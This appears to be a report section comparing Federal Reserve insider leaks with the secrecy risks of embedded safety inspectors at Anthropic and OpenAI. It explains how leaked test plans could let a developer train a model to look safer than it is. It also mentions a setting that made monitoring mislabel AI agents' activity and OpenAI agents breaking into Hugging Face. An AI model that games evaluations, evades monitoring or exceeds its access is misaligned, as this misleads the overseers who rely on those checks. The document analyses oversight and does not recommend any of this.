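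The Reserve Banks could easily have missed such warnings, because the Board had no procedure for sharing what it knew. The evaluators described an employee who left the Board after officials had identified serious concerns. Two Reserve Banks then considered that person for jobs, the president of one of them met the person, and a third hosted a presentation of the person's research.

To explain the slow progress, one senior official told the evaluators that the Board had resisted a single program because each division wanted to respond to incidents in its own way. A consultant hired by the Board in 2024 found that its academic culture made people see warning systems as punitive or unnecessary. Such resistance is understandable, because an economist who expects security staff to question every large file may collaborate less with outsiders, and the Fed would then lose some of the research it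 hires economists to do.

### The employee who retired in July 2024

On September 28, 2026, the inspector general published an alert about another departing employee, from the Board's international finance division. Bracken (2026), in *Fed employee repeatedly removed sensitive files, watchdog finds*, describes four episodes:

- In 2021 the employee copied hundreds of FOMC files to an unencrypted USB drive, and said afterward that the drive had seemed to be encrypted. A supervisor gave a verbal reminder but kept no written record.
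- In 2023 the employee tried to email confidential FOMC information to a personal account. The Board's technology staff blocked the message, and the employee called it "inadvertent".
- Later in 2023 the software reported that the employee might have copied 83 sensitive FOMC files to an unencrypted drive. Reviewers decided that these alerts were false and that the files were public.
- In the last 90 days before retiring, the employee set off 279 alerts. Of these, 111 possibly involved sensitive FOMC material and another 40 possibly involved restricted Board documents.

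The employee printed documents, copied data into a notepad application, emailed several personal accounts and again used an unencrypted drive. *Fed watchdog flags apparent data breaches by retiring staff member* (Derby, 2026) reports that the Board had issued that drive. Some of the alerts came three days before what investigators understood to be a personal trip to a country on the Board's restricted list. The employee had been warned about the rules before, but had not asked permission to remove the information.

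None of this proves that the employee leaked anything. Derby reports that the inspector general found too little evidence to open a misconduct investigation, because many of the alerts were false and the records did not clearly show what the employee had taken. People retiring from a long research career might want to keep their work, as Venkatesh Rao's lawyer said of him. But the Board was partly responsible for the lack of clear records. It did not fully recover the information or resolve the incident at the time, and the inspector general's auditors learned of it only in July 2025, a year after the employee left.

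In this case the technology mostly worked. It detected the copying in 2021, blocked an email in 2023 and produced a long list of alerts in 2024. Two people could have read the 151 most worrying alerts in a few days. Bracken quotes the inspector general as blaming "a collective lack of action across multiple divisions". A simpler remedy for the USB drives would have been to stop issuing unencrypted ones and block the rest.

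Security staff would have fewer false alerts to check if they concentrated on people who are leaving instead of trying to watch everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 employees with access to sensitive information leave in a year, that four of them are taking documents they shouldn't, and that the software flags all four along with a tenth of the others. Reviewers would have to check about 24 people, and one in six would be a real case. Applying the same test to 3,000 employees would mean checking about 300 people to find the same four. Cho, McCarthy, Tahmasebi and Rao all took files when they were about to leave, but the method would miss someone like Thompson or Gross, who had no plans to go.

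### What the Board has promised

The Board agreed with all nine recommendations in the July report and all nine in the September alert. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), published on October 30, still described the gaps in handling departing employees as needing the Board's immediate attention.

In June, the Board gave the inspector general a plan to create a central office, overseen by a committee of executives, that will collect warnings from every division. The Board will also set clear rules for when to involve the inspector general or the FBI, give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and train everyone once a year. It aims to do all this by the end of 2026. A list of its most important information is due in early 2027, and measures of whether the program is working are due by the end of that year.

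A central office of this kind would probably have helped in 2022 and 2024, because someone outside the employee's division would have had to look at the alerts. It would not have stopped Lacker's phone call. It also belongs to the Board, but eight of the eleven known cases, including the Goldman and Medley leaks, involved people at the Reserve Banks. The July evaluation did not assess the Reserve Banks' own programs, but a separate internal Fed review did and found that they had no common standards for reporting a suspected insider or calling in law enforcement.

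## What do inspectors inside AI developers see, and what binds them to secrecy?

In the fall of 2026, two of the largest AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside safety inspectors work on site. The inspectors come from private organizations and are there because the developers agreed to have them. They can see unreleased models, training records and internal safety tests. Contracts and trade secret law bind them to secrecy, but the published terms contain little about where they may work afterward.

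### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that they can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

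Anthropic likens the team to resident bank examiners. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he promised the access in September. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. How much it removes seems to depend on how much the inspectors have seen. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal Anthropic report, and Anthropic redacted nothing, although the older terms then in force let it block publication altogether.

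Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on much deeper access. METR reported that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The redactions keep Anthropic's secrets from readers, but METR's staff still know them.

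Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

### Four organizations at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outsiders employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published November 16, 2026, announced only pilot projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three mainly evaluate AI models, while Goodfire studies their internal workings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an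 employee's.

The terms differ between the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of them.

| Organization | What its staff can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models, some training data, and records from monitoring; six people for four months | Two reports, after any redactions of confidential information |
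| METR | Versions of a model saved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with test results and monitoring records | Its findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce | A handful of models, selected safety tests, and transcripts of earlier runs; six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, after any redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

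Several inspectors can read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This helps them find deception, but a rival could train a model on the same text.

OpenAI cannot redact a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavorable. However, Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement.

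Transluce has published the fullest list of terms. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it also lets the company keep out an inspector it finds too critical. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will see them.

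The list doesn't mention later employment, but OpenAI's own protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period could keep a recent OpenAI employee off an assessment, or stop an assessor from going straight to a job at OpenAI. For secrecy, it matters more whether the period also stops an assessor from going straight to a rival.

### Can an inspector copy the weights?

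OpenAI lists "model checkpoints" and source code among what its assessors may receive, depending on what an assessment needs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, saved partway through training. But an inspector can work with a checkpoint without holding a copy. METR's agreement refers to "sampling" checkpoints, which means sending them questions and collecting the answers. Transluce's staff will work on devices that OpenAI provides.

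Goodfire probably comes closest to the weights, because studying a model's internals means reading the numbers inside it while it runs, but its researchers could do this on OpenAI's computers. None of the terms that Transluce has published or Mowshowitz quotes lets an inspector take weights away. At Anthropic, an inspector's access to the weights depends on what the company's own risk-assessment staff can reach, which is not public.

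The size of a model's weights gives developers some protection against leaks. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one to two terabytes, at least 20 times as much data as the Fed employee in the 2022 case uploaded in a month. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its network has a good chance of noticing a transfer that large. But an inspector could remember the idea behind a better training method and explain it in a few minutes.

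### What others would pay to know

| What an inspector could learn | Who might pay for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and computing resources | Rival developers, foreign states | To copy an advance without repeating the failed experiments |
| Abilities of unreleased models, and release dates | Rivals, investors | To time a competing product or a trade |
| Security weaknesses and gaps in monitoring | Foreign states, criminals | To break in or steal weights |
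| Records of incidents and failed safety tests | Investors, rivals | To anticipate a delay, a lawsuit or an investigation |
| The inspectors' own unpublished tests | The developer under inspection | To prepare a model for them |

Nobody has published prices for any of this, so the middle column is guesswork. Anthropic's redactions are good evidence for the first row, because a company would want to black out most of the key evidence in a flattering or neutral report only if it thought rivals could use it. Anthropic could also have wanted to hide something embarrassing, though METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

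Investors have a growing interest in the information in the second and fourth rows. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Once its shares traded, an inspector who knew that its next model was disappointing, or that a safety problem would delay it, could bet against them. Prediction markets already take bets on AI releases. In its confidentiality rules, METR warns staff against forecasting on these markets about anything they may have inside knowledge of.

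Knowledge of a security weakness is most valuable before the developer fixes it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is normal practice in computer security, but it means an inspector may know for weeks or months about a weakness that can still be exploited.

Unlike the secrets in the other rows, the one in the last row belongs to the inspectors. A developer that knows which tasks METR will set can train its model on similar ones, much as KPMG's partners reworked the audits they knew inspectors would check. The model would then look safer, or less capable of something dangerous, than it is. METR eventually publishes much of its testing work, so only the unpublished part is useful for this.

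An evaluator that works with several developers holds the secrets of competing companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Each developer that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how fast it was progressing. Anyone who had read all of these submissions would have known more about who was ahead than any of the developers did.

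### The inspectors' own rules

METR tries to prevent that by limiting what its own staff can see. In February, METR (2026) said it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation may see its answers. They are supposed to use the codename even when talking to each other. Many of METR's other employees should therefore not know which developer's model is being tested.

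New staff get individual training in which a colleague plays an outsider asking awkward questions. Similar practice might have helped Jeffrey Lacker in his phone call with Medley's analyst. The policy also warns staff that denying they have access to something can reveal information, because if they later refuse to comment on something else, the refusal stands out.

METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong. Its software collects records from most of its platforms and looks for signs of unauthorized access, and alerts unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior. As described, this is stricter than the Fed Board's handling of its departing employees, but METR wrote the description itself. Most of its rules are meant to prevent accidents, and they would be less effective against an inspector who intended to sell information they had learned legitimately.

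Evaluators are also targets for hackers, who may find them easier to attack than the developers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May someone systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) concluded that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. Having inspectors work on the developer's own devices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, reduces this risk.

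### What the law adds

A developer can sue an inspector who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but a nonprofit or a young researcher could pay for only a small fraction of the damage. The threat of losing all future access probably deters the nonprofit more than a lawsuit does, and the threat of prosecution probably does more to deter the researcher.

Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unreleased training methods should qualify easily. The law requires intent, however, so it would not normally cover an inspector who reveals something by accident. It might not cover everything in an incident log either, since a list of a company's mistakes is not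 valuable in the same way as its methods.

Government inspectors would be under different rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would also put evaluators inside the leading developers, require risk assessments, and let the government block risky training. Congress had passed neither as of early December.

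If the evaluators were federal employees, several existing laws would apply to them without any new secrecy clause:

- The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without authority. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, and the employee must also lose the job.
- A conflict-of-interest law bars them from working on a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job.
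- Former employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a particular investigation, that they personally handled while in office.

None of these laws would stop an evaluator from resigning and joining the inspected developer, or its closest rival, the following week. Congress would have to add a restriction to the bill, like the one it imposed on senior bank examiners in 2004. The Trade Secrets Act covers only government officers and employees, so it might not cover an evaluator employed by a government contractor.

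### Who moves between developers and evaluators

People in this field change jobs often, and many evaluators used to work for developers. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models safe, then founded the organization that METR grew out of. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

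*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique, gives the most detailed map of the ties between developers, the charities that fund safety research, and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organizations. For example, the head of one member organization, Guidelight, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman concluded that staff move freely between all three groups, but he did not count the moves and described the map as "by no means exhaustive", so it does not show how common they are.

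Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examined AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Evaluators who follow it must state whether any of their staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. This requirement doesn't cover people who have just left a developer, have recently consulted for one, or hope to join one. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the past 48 months as relevant.

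He gives an example of each:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. METR's AEF-1 checklist for the report did not mention his previous job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on how AI might persuade people, and OpenAI credited him as a contributor to its safety documentation for the model GPT-4o. He later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
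- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The correct answer on the checklist was still "No".

The third is the most serious. Someone hoping for an offer from a company has a direct reason to please it, while someone who has left may feel loyal to it or resent it. The job seeker may also soon be able to tell the company how METR works. A federal employee in the same situation would have had to step aside. In METR's defense, Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own published disclosures. METR also asks itself whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

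Organizations also have ties to each other. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now studies the training of OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Both developers had reasons to value Goodfire that were unrelated to each other's secrets, but an investor normally hears how a company's main projects are going.

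In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that developers not own or govern the organizations that inspect them, do other significant business with those organizations, or make payment depend on the findings. These conditions apply to organizations, so an individual inspector could meet all of them and still accept a job from the developer a month later.

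As with bank examiners, people who change jobs bring useful knowledge with them, and there are few places outside the developers to learn how companies train large models. METR also reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees, as Gyges points out. So secrets could also spread in casual conversation, without anyone changing jobs.

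### How developers already lose secrets

Inspectors add a few people to the thousands who already have access. Employees are the most obvious source of leaks. On October 9, 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

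Employees also move directly between rivals. In 2025 the developer xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied its confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

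Outsiders can get into a developer's systems through its suppliers. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). The exposed material did not include weights or source code.

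Some employees disclose information because they think the public should know it. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's firings that October showed the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. Inspectors may face the same choice about disclosure if a developer redacts a finding they think people urgently need. They can accept the redaction, complain through the agreed channels, or leak the finding. Transluce's agreement lets its staff take such disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, which makes leaking less tempting.

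## How far do the Fed cases carry over to inspectors at AI developers?

An AI inspector who joins a rival developer and keeps a friend on the inspection team could repeat much of what Rohit Bansal and Jason Gross did in 2014. Developers can guard their files better than the New York Fed did, but they have less power than the Fed over a firm that ends up with their secrets. There is little direct evidence on how far the Fed cases carry over. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first embedded assessment, an inspection by outsiders with access like an employee's, only in March 2026.

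### A hypothetical leak

Suppose an inspector named Dana works for a nonprofit evaluator and spends six months inside a developer called Alder. A rival developer, Birch, then hires her. Her friend Lee stays at the evaluator and still works in Alder's offices. The evaluator will test Birch's next model in three months. Dana asks Lee what those tests will be and what the evaluator has found at Alder. This hypothetical follows the order of events in the 2014 Fed case.

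Dana could change jobs about as easily as Bansal, who joined Goldman despite his restriction notice. No US statute restricts where a private evaluator's staff may work next, so only a contract could limit Dana's choice.

Once at Birch, she could do damage without asking Lee for anything, and more easily than a bank examiner could. Birch might reasonably ask her to prepare its next model for outside testing, and most of what she used in that job would be ordinary expertise. But a single remark about how far along Alder's unreleased model was could change what Birch releases and when. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff against such remarks, for example that no developer is close to managing a particular task. Someone who has seen several developers' private models reveals something about them by saying this.

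The request to Lee would be no different from Bansal's dealings with Gross, since each involves two friends who used to work together. METR's codenames for unreleased models would not help much, because Dana already knows which developer she inspected.

Whether Lee could get her the information she wanted depends on whose secret it was. If Lee's employer limited access to each evaluation as METR does, he would know a good deal about Alder and almost nothing about Birch's other rivals. But METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely with its staff. If Lee's employer did the same, he could probably find the plans for testing Birch even if he was not working on that evaluation.

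It would be harder for Lee to copy Alder's files than it was for Gross to email documents, because Lee would be using a laptop that Alder owns and can monitor. The test plans would be easier to take, since they would be on the evaluator's own systems. Some findings are also short enough for Lee to remember and describe over dinner. For example, METR found in its March assessment that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software mislabel the activity of its AI agents, so monitoring would be much less likely to cover it.

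Birch could hide its use of the material more easily than Goldman, whose client presentations left evidence outside the firm. If Birch trained its model on tasks similar to the planned tests, the evaluator would see only a better score. The evaluator might then report that a dangerous model was safe. The same could happen without deliberate cheating if Dana's documents ended up in the training data and the model learned about the tests from them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, points out that a checklist fails against a system that can read it and plan around it, which a bank's loan portfolio can't do.

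A leak of Alder's unpublished results would be more likely to be discovered than a leak of the plans for testing Birch's own model. A colleague at Birch who saw Alder's results would have good reason to be suspicious, because Birch had no lawful way to get them. Goldman's bankers, by contrast, were used to clients showing them confidential papers. The testing plans would look less odd, since evaluators sometimes discuss their methods with the developer. A suspicious colleague would also be less sure where to report the leak. Goldman told its regulators, but Birch would have to admit the leak to its inspectors or to a competitor.

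### Why the risk could be larger than at the Fed

AI inspection is a small field. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, and Charnock and colleagues say relatively few organizations are qualified to do embedded assessments. A bank examiner who wants a job in industry can choose among thousands of banks, most of which do not compete with the one they examined, but an inspector who wants to keep working on the most advanced AI models has only a few companies to choose from, nearly all of which compete with each other.

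Those companies can also pay more. Gyges describes METR's people as working among friends "while drawing non-profit salaries", which is unkind but identifies a real incentive. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay. Fair pay would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Inspectors are not supposed to own shares in a developer they evaluate, so taking a job there is the most obvious way for them to benefit from its growth.

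Inspectors may learn a lot that nobody planned to show them. Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Charnock and colleagues expect that inspectors will sometimes overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of their review, and that employees may tell them about concerns they have not raised with management. They also worry about tacit knowledge, such as how engineers solve a security problem, and an email filter cannot detect such knowledge.

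METR has worked with five developers, whereas a senior Fed examiner is usually assigned long-term to one bank or banking group. Competitors can also reuse an AI developer's secrets more easily than a bank's. A better training method could help any developer that learned it, while news of one bank's bad loans interests other banks mostly as gossip or a chance to trade.

Consulting firms face a temptation more like the one at Goldman, where bankers used the Fed's papers to win business from clients. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so its evaluators will have colleagues whose clients would like early news of a model's weaknesses. Nobody has accused Accenture of misusing what it learns.

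### Why it could be modest

The 2014 leak did limited harm, as far as anyone has shown. If Lee told Dana about a flaw that Alder fixed the following week, that might also do little harm.

A developer's own staff are a much larger source of risk because there are so many of them. Suppose that 300 of a developer's 3,000 employees and two of its six resident inspectors leave in a year. Even if a departing inspector were ten times as likely as a departing employee to pass on secrets, inspectors would account for only about 6% of the leaks. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the fact that inspectors know other developers' secrets and the evaluator's unpublished tests, which employees usually do not. Still, a developer that wants to keep its training methods from rivals should probably worry first about them hiring its engineers.

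Charnock and colleagues go further and write that, with strong enough restrictions, inspectors could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. This is plausible for leaked files, since a developer can already control an inspector's laptop. It is less convincing for what inspectors remember, because it depends on cooling-off periods that cover work for rivals, and the terms that developers and evaluators have published do not clearly include these.

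Remote evaluation also has risks, because the evaluator may need deep access to a model over the internet. Charnock and colleagues argue that inspectors working on site, on the developer's machines, can get deeper access under tighter security. Embedding inspectors could therefore let them hear more secrets than remote evaluators would, but make it less likely that an outsider steals the weights.

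### What the number of examiners can show

Estimating a leak rate requires a count of the people who could have leaked. The Fed's one-year rule covered about 100 senior examiners in 2014, apparently including Bansal, since he received a restriction notice. The group's membership changed over the years, and Gross was not senior enough to belong to it, so one known leaker out of 100, though alarming, is not a reliable rate.

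Many more people examine banks for the Fed. Four people who held such jobs are known to have taken, passed on or traded on confidential information from 2011 through 2024: Gross, Bansal, Jeffrey Cho and Robert Thompson. If an average of 3,000 people held these jobs in those years, that is four cases in 42,000 person-years, or about one case a year for every 10,500 people.

The calculation supports the claim that proven cases are rare, even if the real workforce were half or twice as large. But it doesn't measure how often examiners leak, because that depends on how many leakers are caught. If investigators catch one leaker in five, the true rate is about one in 2,100 a year, and if they catch one in fifty, it is one in 210.

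The count of known leaks is even less useful for judging people who change jobs. If 5% of the 3,000 left for the industry each year, about 2,100 would have left over the period. Bansal is the only one clearly known to have leaked to his new employer, but anyone who leaked more carefully would be missing from the count.

For the six METR employees at Anthropic, a rate of one in 10,500 would mean one leak every 1,750 years, and a rate of one in 210 would mean one every 35 years. We could therefore tell very little from several years without a known leak about which rate was closer to the truth. The rates also come from government employees who mostly had confidential information about only one bank, so there is no strong reason to expect AI inspectors to leak at either rate.

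### Contracts, borders and things that cannot be taken back

Gyges calls the comparison with bank supervisors false, because examiners work for a government that can send bankers to prison, while Anthropic can dismiss METR. This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, but METR's weaker position partly helps with secrecy. An evaluator that depends on developers' permission has a powerful reason to prevent leaks, since one serious leak could end its access to all of them. The same dependence might also make it slow to admit a leak.

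The Fed owns its confidential supervisory information (CSI), and its rules bind even outsiders such as Joseph Jiampietro. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in AI inspection, by contrast, a contract binds only those who sign it. Lee and his employer would have signed one with Alder, but Birch would not have. Alder would still have some protection under trade secret law, because it could sue Birch for using information that Birch knew, or should have known, Dana had obtained improperly.

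The evaluator's test plans have weaker protection. The evaluator would have to show that the plans were valuable because they were secret, which is hard for a nonprofit that publishes much of its work and does not sell it. Yet a leak of these plans may do the most damage to public safety.

Confidential information can also get out when a court orders a private evaluator to hand over its records. The Fed can usually prevent such disclosure of its examination material by claiming a legal privilege. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators promise to warn the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep the material confidential.

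Goldman was in some ways an ideal recipient of leaked information. It reported the leak and paid the penalties, partly because regulators had power over its whole business. An American AI developer could face a costly lawsuit, but it has no equivalent regulator to which it must report a leak. A foreign developer or intelligence service would not report anything, and a US court would struggle to collect from it. *Who Can Say No?* says the analogy with bank supervision fails across national borders. The Fed has the same problem, though. US prosecutors could charge the adviser John Rogers but had no way to punish the Chinese government.

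Information also loses value at different speeds. Bank A's rating was valuable for one night. Findings about an unreleased model might matter for a few months, until the developer releases it or trains another. Copied model weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but their owner cannot recall them, and whoever has them can keep running the model and try to remove its safeguards.

This difference matters less for inspectors than it might seem, because they can do most of their work without a copy of the weights. The more realistic danger is that an inspector reveals a security weakness that someone else uses to steal the weights. A leak of a few sentences could then have a permanent effect, unlike any of the known Fed leaks.

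### Matching safeguards to steps

Developers and evaluators are still free to design these arrangements. As Anthropic acknowledged in September, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Dana and Lee appear again in the table.

| Step | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dana joins Birch | Cooling-off period that covers rival developers | Fewer qualified recruits |
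| Dana asks Lee for help | Inspectors report contact about their work from former colleagues now at developers | Ordinary conversations become risky |
| Lee looks up the test plans | Access only for people on that evaluation | Fewer colleagues can spot mistakes in the tests |
| Lee copies Alder's files | Alder's devices, activity logs and checks on outgoing notes | Alder can see what its inspectors are investigating |
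| Lee repeats what he remembers | Keeping inspectors away from work they do not need to see | They may miss problems outside their assignment |
| Birch trains on the tests | New tests when someone who knows the old ones joins a developer | Extra work, and scores that are harder to compare |
| Birch keeps quiet | Legal duty to report, with penalties for using leaked material | Needs legislation, and has little force abroad |

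Replacing the tests probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it works even if Dana, Lee and Birch are all dishonest. The Fed could not easily have done this in 2014, since it would have needed a new way to examine risk management, but an evaluator writes new tasks all the time. Restricting the test plans to the people who need them would also take little effort, and would protect the evaluator's own secrets with a method that METR already uses for developers' secrets.

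Other fields offer models for controlling copies. In US patent cases, reviewers may read the other side's source code only on that side's secured computers, and cannot take copies away. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. Read-only access would be too strict for some AI inspections, because an inspector checking whether a monitor can be fooled has to try to fool it. Charnock and colleagues caution that a developer with too much control over inspectors' notes could undermine the inspectors' independence. As a compromise, a third party such as an outside law firm could check the notes before they leave the building.

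Logs would help only if someone reviewed them promptly, which the Fed's Board repeatedly failed to do. At Alder, the reviewer should probably be someone outside the team under inspection. Otherwise, managers could learn which employees had talked to the inspectors.

Charnock and colleagues recommend considering cooling-off periods for jobs at both the inspected developer and its competitors, but accept that these could make recruitment harder. They think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to developers, because so few people have the skills. They also suggest rotating inspectors between reviews to stop them getting too close to the developers they inspect. Rotation would also increase the number of people who know each developer's secrets.

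California law is another obstacle, because the state's courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, and METR and several leading developers are based there. A nonprofit could instead pay departing staff to wait before joining a developer. If two people on salaries of $250,000 left each year, paying each of them for a year would cost $500,000, a noticeable sum for an organization of 35. Developers could promise not to hire one another's recent inspectors, but that agreement might break competition law. A statute like the one for senior bank examiners would avoid these problems.

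Lawmakers have so far focused more on requiring inspections than on where inspectors work next. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. That requirement will increase the number of people who know several developers' secrets, and does not by itself limit where an auditor may work afterward.

A duty on recipient firms would affect Birch more directly than any restriction on Dana. It would also give Birch a reason to ask new employees what they have brought with them, which Goldman failed to do with Bansal. Penalties should be clearly lower for firms that report a leak promptly than for firms that hide one. Large penalties could still make companies wary of hiring former inspectors, which would discourage people from becoming inspectors. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that investors, insurers and cloud computing providers make supervision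 a condition of doing business with a developer. These businesses could add a duty to report leaks to their conditions without waiting for Congress, although the paper concedes that such pressure works only on those willing to accept it.

### When secrecy gets in the way of safety

Rules on contact could do the most harm if a developer applied them to the wrong conversations. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact while it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job," and said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

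OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and did not link the firings to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also denied firing the three over safety concerns or for speaking out. Jasmine Wang, one of the three, said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove. According to the letter the three published, another, Mikita Balesni, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

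Outsiders can't judge who is right without OpenAI's evidence. Either way, if other employees believe that talking to an inspector can get them fired, they will say less, and the inspector will lose the frankness that secrecy is supposed to protect. A rule against leaks should therefore state in writing what employees may tell inspectors, and reserve its strictest limits for contact with people at rival companies.

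Secrecy can also leave the public with a less accurate picture than the inspectors have. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

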